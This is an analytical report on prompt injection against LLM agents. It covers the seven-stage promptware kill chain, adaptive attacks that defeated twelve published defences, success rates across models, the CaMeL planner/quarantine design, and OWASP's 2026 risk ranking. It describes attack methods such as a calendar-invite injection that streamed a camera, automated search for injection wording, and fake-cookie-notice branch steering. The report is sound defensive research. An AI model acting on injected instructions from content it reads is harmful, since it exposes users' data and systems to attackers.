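*GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* allows several labels for each of its 7,725 cases, which avoids forcing an attack into one category. However, one attack can then count toward several totals, and the dataset includes research demonstrations as well as real attacks. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* instead records separately what started an incident, what the agent could reach and whether a safeguard worked. For Cline, this would record both the injected title and the excessive access that made it dangerous.

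### Prompt injection as the first stage of malware

Four researchers, including Ben Nassi and Bruce Schneier, have proposed a different solution to the labelling problem. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, argue that "prompt injection" describes only the first stage of many attacks. They call prompts that act like malware "promptware" and divide an attack into seven stages:

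1. Initial access: the prompt enters the model's context.
2. Privilege escalation: a jailbreak overcomes the model's refusals.
3. Reconnaissance: the prompt gets the model to reveal what data and tools it can reach.
4. Persistence: the instructions stay in the agent's memory or in stored documents.
5. Command and control: the application fetches new instructions from the attacker.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other programs or people.
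7. Actions on objective: the attacker steals data, takes money or does other damage.

An attack can skip stages. In an essay also called *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) describe a demonstration in which researchers put instructions in the title of a Google Calendar invitation. The instructions stayed there until the user asked about upcoming meetings. Google's assistant then opened Zoom and streamed the user's camera. The attack skipped reconnaissance and command and control.

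Brodt and colleagues applied the stages to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. Four or more stages were present in none of the 3 cases from 2023, 7 of the 12 from 2024, and 15 of the 21 after that. No case had more than five. They conclude that prompt injection has evolved into a way of delivering malware.

The trend is weaker evidence about criminals than it may seem, because most of the cases are demonstrations and the increase partly reflects what researchers chose to try. The definition of persistence is also broad enough to include a malicious email that sits in a mailbox until an assistant retrieves it, which is how EchoLeak reaches four stages. If waiting to be retrieved did not count, five of the 22 cases with four or more stages would drop to three stages.

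The proposal is more useful as a guide to defence. Brodt and colleagues found many protections against the first two stages but only three against lateral movement, three against command and control, and none against reconnaissance. Schneier and colleagues, David C and OpenAI all recommend planning for injections that succeed. The Cline case supports this advice, since several later controls could have prevented the release even after the agent had followed the instructions in the title.

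But the seven stages fit only the beginning of the Cline attack. The attacker didn't need to jailbreak Cline's agent, because installing a package is a normal task for a coding agent. After the installation script started, the attacker no longer needed the model. Ordinary programs altered the cache, copied the token and published the package. Brodt and colleagues recognise that running code "may start a new kill chain" unrelated to promptware, so their model doesn't cover this later part of the attack. Separate build jobs and short-lived credentials would have helped there. A defender who used only the seven stages might monitor the agent's memory and messages without checking which release jobs share its cache.

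Amazon Q fits even less well. It is not among the 36 cases, although it happened within the period they cover. The attacker got in with a stolen token and used a prompt only at the end, so a defence designed around malicious prompts would have had nothing to detect until the extension was on customers' computers.

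## Whether prompt injection can be fixed: twelve defences and CaMeL

When an attack on an agent starts with a malicious prompt, the developer can try to keep the model from following the prompt, or can build the agent so that following it does little harm. Most published defences take the first approach. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations attacked twelve of them and got past all twelve. CaMeL, a design from earlier that year, takes the second approach. It offers a guarantee that none of the twelve could, but only for some tasks and some kinds of harm.

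### Four kinds of defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, chose well-known defences that work in different ways. Two of them, RPO and Circuit Breakers, deal with jailbreaks. The other ten deal with prompt injection:

| Kind | How it works | Defences tested |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra wording tells the model which text matters | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching |
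| Training | The model practises on examples of attacks | StruQ, Meta SecAlign |
| Filtering | A separate model classifies text as safe or unsafe | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor |
| Secret knowledge | A hidden test shows whether a text changes the model's behaviour | Data Sentinel, MELON |

Spotlighting puts markers around trusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model keeps following the request. StruQ and Meta SecAlign are forms of the trained separation described earlier.

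Data Sentinel and MELON are defences based on secret knowledge. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the word, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead. MELON runs the agent twice, and the second time it replaces the user's request with a harmless one to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent tries to send the same email in both runs, for example, the instruction to send it probably came from the tool output rather than the user.

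### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates protection

Most of the original papers had reported near-zero success rates for attackers. These rates often came from tests with a fixed collection of attack texts, such as the one included in AgentDojo, a popular benchmark for agents. AgentDojo simulates an office assistant with tools for email, calendars, travel and chat. Each test case combines a user's task, such as listing the people invited to an event, with an attacker's goal, such as sending an email to a particular address. The attacker's text is in something the agent will read, and a program checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal.

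AgentDojo's standard attack is a single template that presents the attacker's goal as an important instruction. Developers can train a model or filter to recognise that template without making it resist other wording. Models have also improved since the template appeared. GPT-5 Mini resisted it in every case with no added defence, but a search for better wording succeeded in 75 per cent of cases. Testing a filter on GPT-5 Mini with the standard template therefore can't show whether the filter works, because the attack already fails without it.

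Nasr and colleagues point out that researchers had already made this mistake with image classifiers. For about a decade, other teams regularly broke published defences with variants of known attacks. The usual standard in security is to assume the attacker knows how the defence works and adapts to it.

### How the attackers adapted

Each automated attack uses a program that repeatedly proposes texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results and uses the best texts to propose more.

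For the AgentDojo tests, the team used an evolutionary search. A language model received earlier attempts, with their scores and the agent's responses, and wrote new variants. Another model graded each variant from 1 to 10, because recording only success or failure would not have shown which failures came close. The search kept a varied pool of strong candidates and could query the target up to 800 times per case.

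The team attacked StruQ and Data Sentinel with reinforcement learning instead, which trains the attacking model using its scores. The model had 32 sessions on each example, with five attempts per session. This method can go wrong if the score is a poor measure of success. At first, the model attacking StruQ earned high scores by repeating a phrase many times, which made the target likely to echo it but revealed little about the defence. The team checked all successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

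The team also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote an attack, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and revised the attack. Shorter successful attacks earned more points, so people had a reason to keep shortening one that already worked.

These are the 2025 results for the search, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model. The last column gives the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that the agent completed.

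| Defence | Fixed template succeeded | Search succeeded | Median queries to first success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

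The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model, rose from 5 to 96 per cent. The attack on StruQ succeeded in every case. Against Data Sentinel, the attacking model made the target do a different task from the one assigned, with over 80 per cent accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

The search succeeds on a case if any of its queries works, so it had many more chances than the template. But it usually didn't need that many, since half of its successes against Spotlighting came within 14 queries. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 74 to 39 per cent, which suggests it blocked a lot of legitimate text.

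How much the defences helped depended on the model. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate from 75 to 47 per cent, and PIGuard reduced it to 49 per cent. These differences are uncertain because the search ran only once per case and its results vary a lot between runs.

Human participants did better than the search. Both attempted the same 29 combinations of task, model and defence, and the participants together broke all of them, while the search broke 69 per cent. This comparison favours the participants, since hundreds of people might try the same case. The best individual who attempted all 29 broke 75 per cent.

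The contest also shows why an average success rate can mislead. With MELON, the share of submissions that succeeded against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 11.1 to 0.4 per cent, but participants found 69 successful attacks on MELON across the models. With PromptGuard, the share that succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3 to 23.8 per cent. A filter is unlikely to make a model easier to attack, so the rise probably reflects who took part and how often they resubmitted attacks that worked.

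The strongest objection to these results is that real attackers get less feedback. The search had access to the filter's confidence score and the agent's output, but someone who emails a stranger's assistant normally sees neither. Nasr and colleagues chose to test whether each defence could be broken, not how much work that would take, and they accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. But an attacker can often get similar feedback by practising on a copy of the same model or filter before contacting the victim.

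### What repeated attempts do to a small success rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.01, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the attacker has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. With 500 attempts, that chance rises to about 99 per cent. An attacker could make 500 attempts by sending one email to each employee of a medium-sized company.

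Attempts are not independent if some targets are much harder than others. If an attack works 2 per cent of the time on half of all agents and never on the rest, its average success rate is 1 per cent. An attacker who picks one agent at random and tries 100 times then has a 43 per cent chance of success, compared with 63 per cent if the attempts were independent, and more attempts cannot raise it above 50 per cent.

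Test results for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, follow this pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan:

| Attempts | Measured | Predicted from the first row if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula can also underestimate the danger, because attackers learn from earlier attempts. The attacking model that Nasr and colleagues trained against Data Sentinel scored badly at first, then improved rapidly once a few of its texts had partly worked. For an attacker like this, the hundredth attempt is much more likely to succeed than the first. An attacker who finds a text that works can also send it to other people who use the same agent.

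### The newest figures, from 2026

Some of the evidence comes from Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public contest run with AI developers and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the first round, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models from 2025. The attacker had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in most scenarios, keep any sign of it out of the agent's reply to the user. In one scenario, the attacker had to get the agent to mark an email about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of a summary.

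Attacks sometimes succeeded against all 13 models, with success rates ranging from 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew which action they had to cause, which gave them an advantage over most real attackers. But they asked for a verdict on only a quarter of their attempts, and the rest could not count as successes. Across all models, 3.2 per cent of all attempts succeeded, compared with 12.8 per cent of those submitted for a verdict.

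Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times in 2026. It is also holding a three-week public contest against complete agent products, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. These products include the software around the model, which contains many of the safeguards.

Developers' own reports show clear progress on some tests. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5's largest improvement over Opus 4.8 was in resisting prompt injection. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5 to 2.0 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The comparison is fair because both models took the same test. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on the external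 benchmark.

OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99 per cent for resisting direct injection and 97.13 per cent for indirect injection (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) had described the same pattern for an earlier model, with attacks through tools and outside content succeeding more often than attacks typed into the chat. The two scores come from different tests, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much harder indirect injection is to resist. The indirect score would also show much stronger resistance if attackers had a hundred attempts rather than one.

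The success of a prompt injection can depend more on the setting than on the model. The technology news site VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, even without added safeguards. When the agent operated a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards.

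VentureBeat reported that single attempts by Shade, an adaptive attack tool made by Gray Swan, succeeded against the newer Opus 4.8 in coding 7.03 per cent of the time without safeguards and 2.09 per cent with them. The coding results would show that Opus 4.8 was easier to attack than the older model only if both tests used the same scenarios and attacker.

Even tests that allow the same number of attempts can count success differently. In a browser test of Opus 4.5, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts on each web page. It reported that 8.0 per cent of individual attacks worked against the model alone and 1.4 per cent worked with its newest safeguards. The much higher figure of 63 per cent on Gray Swan's benchmark is the chance that at least one of 100 attempts would work.

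In the most striking recent result, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, which led The Decoder to suggest in a headline that the problem might be solved. But if the scenarios were a random sample, the result would still be consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with up to about 2.3 per cent of similar scenarios being vulnerable, and attackers do not choose scenarios at random.

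A test that records no successful attacks can give a misleading picture of an agent's security. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes how a firm hired by Anthropic tested its coding agent, Claude Code, on 72 scenarios, ran each ten times, and recorded no successful attacks. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for this agent and succeeded in most of a small number of attempts. His website led the agent through a series of ordinary steps, the last of which ran a file he had planted, without ever asking it to do anything harmful. Even a model that ignored every instruction in untrusted text might have taken those steps, so better resistance to prompt injection might not have stopped this attack.

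OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says that its latest models score so well on the common benchmarks that the tests no longer tell them apart. GPT-Red is an attacking model that improves through self-play, and OpenAI uses its attacks to make its other models more robust. This follows a lesson that Nasr and colleagues drew from image classifiers, where training helped only when the attacks kept adapting throughout.

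Outside testers still find attacks that work. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. The company reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider and says its benchmark is the only one known to have succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Models have become much harder to attack since 2025, but nobody has shown that any of them is immune.

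### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL does not need a model that resists injection. Debenedetti and colleagues proposed it in 2025, and its name comes from "Capabilities for Machine Learning". It builds on the dual LLM pattern, which Willison suggested in 2023 and which gives one model the tools and another the untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later paper that extends CaMeL, describes its main parts:

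- The *planner* is a model that receives the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. It never reads untrusted content.
- The *quarantined model* reads untrusted content and extracts information from it. It has no tools.
- The *interpreter* is ordinary software that runs the planner's program, calls the tools and keeps track of where each piece of data came from.

The earlier request was to find the latest email with a travel itinerary and send the flight number to a partner. Suppose the user has typed the partner's address, and the email also contains a hidden request to send the latest sales figures to a stranger.

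First, the planner writes a program like this one, which is simplified:

`email = search_mail("travel itinerary", newest=True)`
`flight = quarantined_model("Find the flight number", email)`
`send_mail(to=partner_address, body=flight)`

The planner has not seen the email, so the hidden request cannot affect the program. The interpreter then runs the first line and stores the email as `email`. It attaches two labels to the email, one recording its sources (here, an outside sender) and the other recording who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities.

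On the second line, the quarantined model reads the email, and the hidden request may well manipulate the model. But it can't search for the sales figures or send anything. It can only return text, which the interpreter stores as `flight` with labels carried over from the email. The planner refers to this text by name without reading it.

Before running the third line, the interpreter compares the labels with a security policy. The recipient's address came from the user, so a sensible policy would allow the message. If the user had asked the assistant to send the sales figures to whatever address the email gave, the program would contain a harmful step from the start. The labels would show that the address came from an outsider and that only employees may read the figures, so the interpreter could block the message.

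CaMeL comes closer to a parameterised query than any of the trained defences, because the program's structure is fixed before the untrusted text arrives. It also solves part of the confused deputy problem. The assistant acts for more than one party, as the compiler at Tymshare did, but CaMeL uses ordinary code to track which data belongs to whom.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), by Garby and colleagues, notes the strong results reported on AgentDojo for both CaMeL and FIDES, a related system from Microsoft. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of their attacks. Five of the fourteen researchers had also worked on CaMeL, but they had a good reason to omit it. In most of the chosen test cases, the attacker wants an action that isn't in CaMeL's plan, so the attack must fail. They also warned that such designs suit a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce how much an agent can do.

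### What CaMeL costs and what it leaves open

AgentDojo is a favourable test for CaMeL because its tasks need short, predictable plans. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and compared the plans. An average AgentDojo plan had about 52 lines of code and 5 tool calls. The plans for computer tasks had 213 lines and 41 tool calls, because the planner could not see the screen and had to prepare for everything that might appear there. About half of each plan was fallbacks that never ran.

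The loss of ability was large. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the computer, the system completed 31 of 109 tasks on the first try and 62, or 57 per cent, in at least one of five tries. The paper describes this as keeping up to 57 per cent of a leading model's performance, but a user who tries a task only once will get a success rate closer to 31 in 109. Stronger planners helped, so the loss may shrink as models improve.

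CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent in these tests. FIDES reached similar results with 29.6 times as many, because it calls its planner again at every step.

The guarantee covers which actions the agent can take, but not whether the data in them is true. In the flight example, a hostile email could still make the quarantined model return the wrong flight number, and the assistant would send it to the partner. For a payment, a policy could require the account number to come from the user or an approved list, but someone has to write that policy and keep it up to date.

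Foerster and colleagues, who include two of CaMeL's designers, showed that false data can also affect which of the planned actions the agent takes. They call this branch steering. A plan for using a website might include closing the cookie notice if there is one. In their test, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's site. The click was in the plan, so the attacker had not added any action.

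The team checked the screenshot against the page's underlying code, which stopped the attack with one type of advertisement but not another. A second model that reviewed each click had trouble telling fake notices from real ones. Labels are little help here because "click at this position" could mean closing a notice or making a purchase, whereas a policy can restrict a tool called `send_mail` much more easily.

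The labels can also be wrong. Suppose a program sets `urgent` to "no" and changes it to "yes" if an email mentions a deadline. If the email doesn't mention one, `urgent` stays "no" and CaMeL still labels it as trusted, even though the email's sender has influenced the value. Garby and colleagues found this gap, and also found that information can leak when CaMeL retries a failed plan. FIDES can make an exception for data with only a few possible values, such as yes or no, on the grounds that an attacker can't do much with it.

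*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to groups of agents, and the gap in the labels remains. The paper describes this gap as a limitation of the interpreter, so better code could close it, as with an ordinary software flaw. According to the paper, though, future agents that plan strategically may find ways to pass information that the interpreter doesn't track.

In some tasks, such as following an installation guide or finding out why a test fails, the right steps depend on what the agent reads along the way. A planner that never sees that content can't list the steps in advance, and this is the hardest limit to remove.

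### Six patterns for less general agents

Many companies don't need a general-purpose agent. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build narrower ones. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

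| Pattern | Example | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | A customer-service agent picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan-then-execute | An assistant decides to read the calendar and email the boss before it opens the calendar | Change the body of the email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice | Get its own file treated as an invoice |
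| Dual LLM | A planner uses an address that a model without tools found, but never reads it | Supply the wrong address |
| Code-then-execute | A planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change the data in the program |
| Context minimisation | A car dealer's chatbot turns a request into a database query, then deletes the request before answering | Affect the query, but not the wording of the answer |

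Map-reduce suits the recruiting tool. A separate model could read each CV and return only a number, and ordinary code could rank the candidates. A hidden instruction in a CV could improve that candidate's score, but it couldn't lower anyone else's or reveal their details. The software engineering agent was a much harder case among the ten applications that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues studied, and they matched only the dual LLM pattern to it.

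They are sceptical of relying on the user to approve each action, since tired or overloaded people approve unsafe ones. They also think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to give reliable security guarantees.

Under the rule David C endorsed, an LLM's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. This applies the same principle without a planner. After opening the airline's email, the flight assistant would have only the airline's privileges. The airline has no right to send mail from the user's account, so the assistant could report the flight number but not forward it. CaMeL can finish the task because the user's request authorised the message before the assistant opened the email. A developer without CaMeL could get a similar result by letting the model fill in a draft and having ordinary code send it to an address the user had already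 chosen.

### What "fixed" can mean

The flaw in mcp-remote is fixed in the sense that nobody who installs the update can suffer that attack. A developer can fix prompt injection in the same sense for a particular agent and a particular harm. If the flight assistant uses CaMeL, the hidden request cannot make it send the sales figures, however the attacker words the request or however often they try, because no line of the assistant's program sends them. An auditor can confirm this by reading the program and the policy, without estimating a success rate.

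A design like this would have stopped the Cline attack at its first step. The agent's job was to read and respond to issues, so its plan would not have needed a shell command, whatever an issue's title contained.

EchoLeak would have been harder for CaMeL to prevent. Copilot's plan would have been to find relevant passages and display an answer, and the data escaped when the browser loaded an image in that answer. CaMeL could have stopped this only if its designers had treated displaying a link or image as an action that needs a policy. They would have had to know that data could escape this way, which Microsoft's engineers had missed.

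No comparable guarantee exists yet for an agent that has to decide its next step from what it reads. Training and filters can still make attacks succeed less often, and the 2026 results suggest that they have. Whether the remaining success rate is low enough depends on how many attempts an attacker gets and what the agent can reach, which is why OWASP and others also advise limiting the agent's permissions. A success rate of 2 per cent after 15 attempts might be acceptable for an agent that drafts replies for a person to check, but not for one that can publish software to millions of people.

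## Where OWASP ranks prompt injection, and what the incident record shows

OWASP, the non-profit whose lists many security teams use to set priorities, put prompt injection first in its August 2026 list of risks to LLM applications, as it had in both earlier editions. For this edition, it checked the opinions of security practitioners against several thousand public records. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten based on those records alone. OWASP says this is because companies defend against prompt injection so hard that few successful attacks become public.

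### The ten entries of August 2026

The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) covers applications that use a model as a component. The document grew from 46 pages to 122, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security testing company Citadelo.

| 2026 rank | Risk | Meaning | 2025 rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | 1 |
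| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The application reveals private or confidential data | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The application has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | A model, dataset or software package from elsewhere is unsafe | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts the training data, stored data or the model itself | 4 |
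| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Requests can use up too much computing power or money | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | A person or program acts on false but credible output | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Users can obtain the system prompt, tool descriptions or other hidden text | 7 (as system prompt leakage) |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in vector-based search reveal or corrupt data | 8 |
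| 10 | Improper output handling | A program uses the model's output without checking it | 5 |

OWASP defines prompt injection broadly. The definition includes cases with no attacker, where a legitimate user's input changes a model's behaviour by accident, and the 2025 list also counted jailbreaks. A broad definition should cover more incidents, which makes the low count more surprising.

The ten entries cover different parts of an attack. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a Chinese-language guide to the document, describes a diagram in which OWASP arranges them in three rings. Prompt injection, supply chain and poisoning are in the outer ring, as ways into a system. The middle ring contains weaknesses that make an attack worse, namely excessive agency, hidden context exposure, vector weaknesses and improper output handling. Disclosure, unbounded consumption and misinformation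 are at the centre, as the harms. OWASP drew the middle four with dashed outlines because they can belong to more than one ring.

EchoLeak, the 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, began with prompt injection, exploited improper output handling through an image that the browser loaded automatically, and ended in disclosure. Prompt injection was a cause and disclosure was the result, so which of them ranks as the bigger risk depends on whether someone is counting causes or results.

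### How OWASP combined votes and incidents

The project's leaders collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail for their software to classify. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the result and the records for one-quarter. The leaders told ReversingLabs that the list is a consensus product and that a single noisy year of data should not override it. They thought a one-quarter weight was enough to move an entry by a tier where opinion and evidence differed widely.

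The weights alone do not explain the order. Suppose OWASP had simply averaged the two sets of ranks. Prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh at best in the records, so its average would be

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

Sensitive information disclosure is the only entry near the top for which OWASP says the vote and the records fully agree. If it came second in both, its average would be 2, and it would have ranked first, ahead of prompt injection. OWASP must therefore have combined something other than simple ranks, or adjusted the result.

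A weighted score could produce the published order. If each risk were scored from 0 to 1 on votes and on incidents, with votes weighted 75% and incidents 25%, prompt injection would get 0.75 with the best possible vote score and no incidents. A rival with the best incident score and a vote score of *v* would get 0.75*v* + 0.25, so it would need a vote score above two-thirds to win. A strong enough vote would therefore keep prompt injection first almost regardless of what the records contain. If votes and incidents counted equally, prompt injection would get 0.5, and the same rival would beat it with any vote score above zero.

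Some of the records also describe flaws rather than incidents. In the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announcement of the list, the founder Steve Wilson describes a test against "thousands of real-world incidents", but an entry in a vulnerability database records a flaw that attackers may never have exploited. EchoLeak, for example, has a CVE record but no known victims. The database of AI harms, by contrast, includes events in which somebody was hurt but no engineer found a flaw to fix.

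The ranking could therefore change with the mix of records from the two kinds of database, even if the risks themselves stayed the same. A chatbot giving a customer false information would rarely be assigned a CVE number, so most records of misinformation probably came from the harms database. Coding errors would more often appear in a vulnerability database.

The classifiers could not sort 1,075 records, about 14 per cent, and dropping them may also have affected the results. Some vulnerability descriptions are too vague to show whether an attack used a prompt, as with the Microsoft record described only as "command injection". If prompt injections are more likely than other flaws to be described this vaguely, dropping the unsorted records lowered prompt injection's share.

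### Misinformation and excessive agency

The vote and the records differed most on misinformation. Practitioners placed it near the bottom, although it ranked near the top in the records, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a post by a company that sells security testing. Misinformation ended up seventh, two places higher than in 2025.

Voters may have been thinking mainly about attackers. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, also from a security vendor, points out that misinformation often involves no attacker, because the model was wrong and something downstream relied on its output. Mend.io concludes that these failures are the most expensive in the record. The evidence doesn't establish this, because a count of records shows how often a type of failure appears, not what it costs.

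Misinformation matters more when a program, rather than a person, acts on the answer. In Invicti's example, a coding assistant reports a critical flaw that doesn't exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. An agent with permission to change the live system might instead try to fix the nonexistent flaw and break something. The result could look the same as that of a prompt injection, and an investigator might struggle to tell which had happened without a record of the agent's input.

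Excessive agency rose from sixth to third. Unbounded consumption rose further, from tenth to sixth, which Mend.io attributes to the vote. OWASP divides excessive agency into too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy, and Citadelo illustrates them with a tool that summarises email. The tool needs to read its user's messages, but if it can also send messages, it has a function it doesn't need. If it can send them from any employee's account, it has too many permissions, and if nobody has to approve the messages, it has too much autonomy. A prompt injection could exploit all three, but they could also lead to harm through a simple misunderstanding.

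*なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a commentary by the Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術, notes that OWASP added little to the description of excessive agency, and takes its rise in the ranking to mean that a known risk had begun to appear in practice. Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the agent security company Zenity, says in OWASP's announcement that expert judgement and the records agree most clearly on this risk. Zenity sells protection against it and supports the project, but the records give the company's claim some support that a vote alone would not.

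Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, objects that restricting agents will make them less secure. He told ReversingLabs that a system can repair itself only if its AI has enough agency to do so. This is a reason to give a repair agent the access its repairs need, which OWASP's definition allows, but it doesn't justify the shell access that Cline gave an agent whose job was to answer bug reports.

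Improper output handling ranks tenth and last, which is harder to reconcile with other evidence. Running a model's output as code was the most common problem among the model-dependent flaws that Ma and colleagues studied. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* says that OWASP moved the entry down because developers understand the problem and can fix it. Advait Patel, who created the OWASP tool DockSec, told ReversingLabs that it fell because everything above it had become more urgent. Neither explanation implies that the flaw is rare or mild. A company whose program executes a model's output should fix that before addressing the nine higher entries.

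OWASP now advises developers to assume that someone will fool the model and to design the rest of the system to prevent serious harm when that happens. One check it recommends before deployment is for Willison's "lethal trifecta", the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send information out. An agent with all three, as Copilot had during EchoLeak, is in danger of leaking data. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. The check doesn't cover every kind of damage, because an agent with no private data and no way to send anything out could still follow an instruction to delete files.

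### Whether strong defences explain the low count

OWASP attributes the low number of recorded prompt injections to a "defense effect". It argues that companies work so hard to stop these attacks that fewer clear cases reach public databases, so the count "understates the risk", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

Defences have improved, as Anthropic's results on Gray Swan's benchmark show. Attackers who would have succeeded in 2024 may now fail, and failed attacks rarely enter the public record.

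But the explanation fits vulnerability databases poorly. A flaw stays in the database even when a customer's defences block attacks that use it, so defences would lower this part of the count only if researchers found fewer flaws to report. HackerOne's figures for 2025 show a steep rise in such findings. Companies also spend heavily on supply-chain security, yet "supply chain" was the label Shifat and colleagues used most often for advisories on LLM software.

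Another difficulty is that Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, successful attacks should be getting more common, unless developers are limiting the damage in other ways. The explanation is also hard to disprove as it stands, because people would have taken a high incident count as support for ranking prompt injection first too.

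A rough formula helps to separate the possible explanations:

recorded prompt injections = attempts × share that succeed × share that someone notices × share that someone publishes × share that gets the label "prompt injection"

Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts and 2 per cent succeed. Victims notice half of the successes and publish a fifth of those, and a classifier labels 30 per cent of the published cases as prompt injection. The database would then contain 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 cases. It would also contain six if attackers had made only 300 attempts with the same success rate and victims had noticed, published and correctly labelled every success. The count alone can't show which is closer to the truth. (The formula leaves out researchers' demonstrations, which add records without any attacker.)

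OWASP's explanation concerns the second factor. The fourth factor is low partly because vendors decline some reports and fix cloud services without issuing a CVE number, which can hide successful demonstrations however good the defences are.

The evidence is stronger for the last factor, the label. Shifat and colleagues allowed several labels for each advisory and marked 18 per cent as prompt injection, which put it third behind supply chain (44 per cent) and excessive agency (20 per cent). The two samples differ in other ways, because Shifat and colleagues used only advisories about open-source software and chose them with keywords such as the names of AI companies. But their result shows that public records can contain plenty of prompt injection when people look for it.

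Their figures also show that a single label could hide many prompt injections. The share of prompt injection would fall from 18 per cent to 5 if a database filed the 13 cases that also involved unsafe output handling or excessive authority under those problems instead. OWASP's categories make this likely, because many prompt injections end in disclosure, which has its own entry. Shifat and colleagues give the example of a flaw in the spacy-llm package. Its record correctly lists a code injection weakness but has no field to show that the attacker's text arrived in a prompt template.

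The third factor is that people may fail to notice successful attacks. A recruiter sees a candidate's high score but not the hidden line that caused it, and an attack such as ShadowLeak may leave nothing in the logs of the victim's employer. By contrast, a company usually notices an unexpected bill from unbounded consumption.

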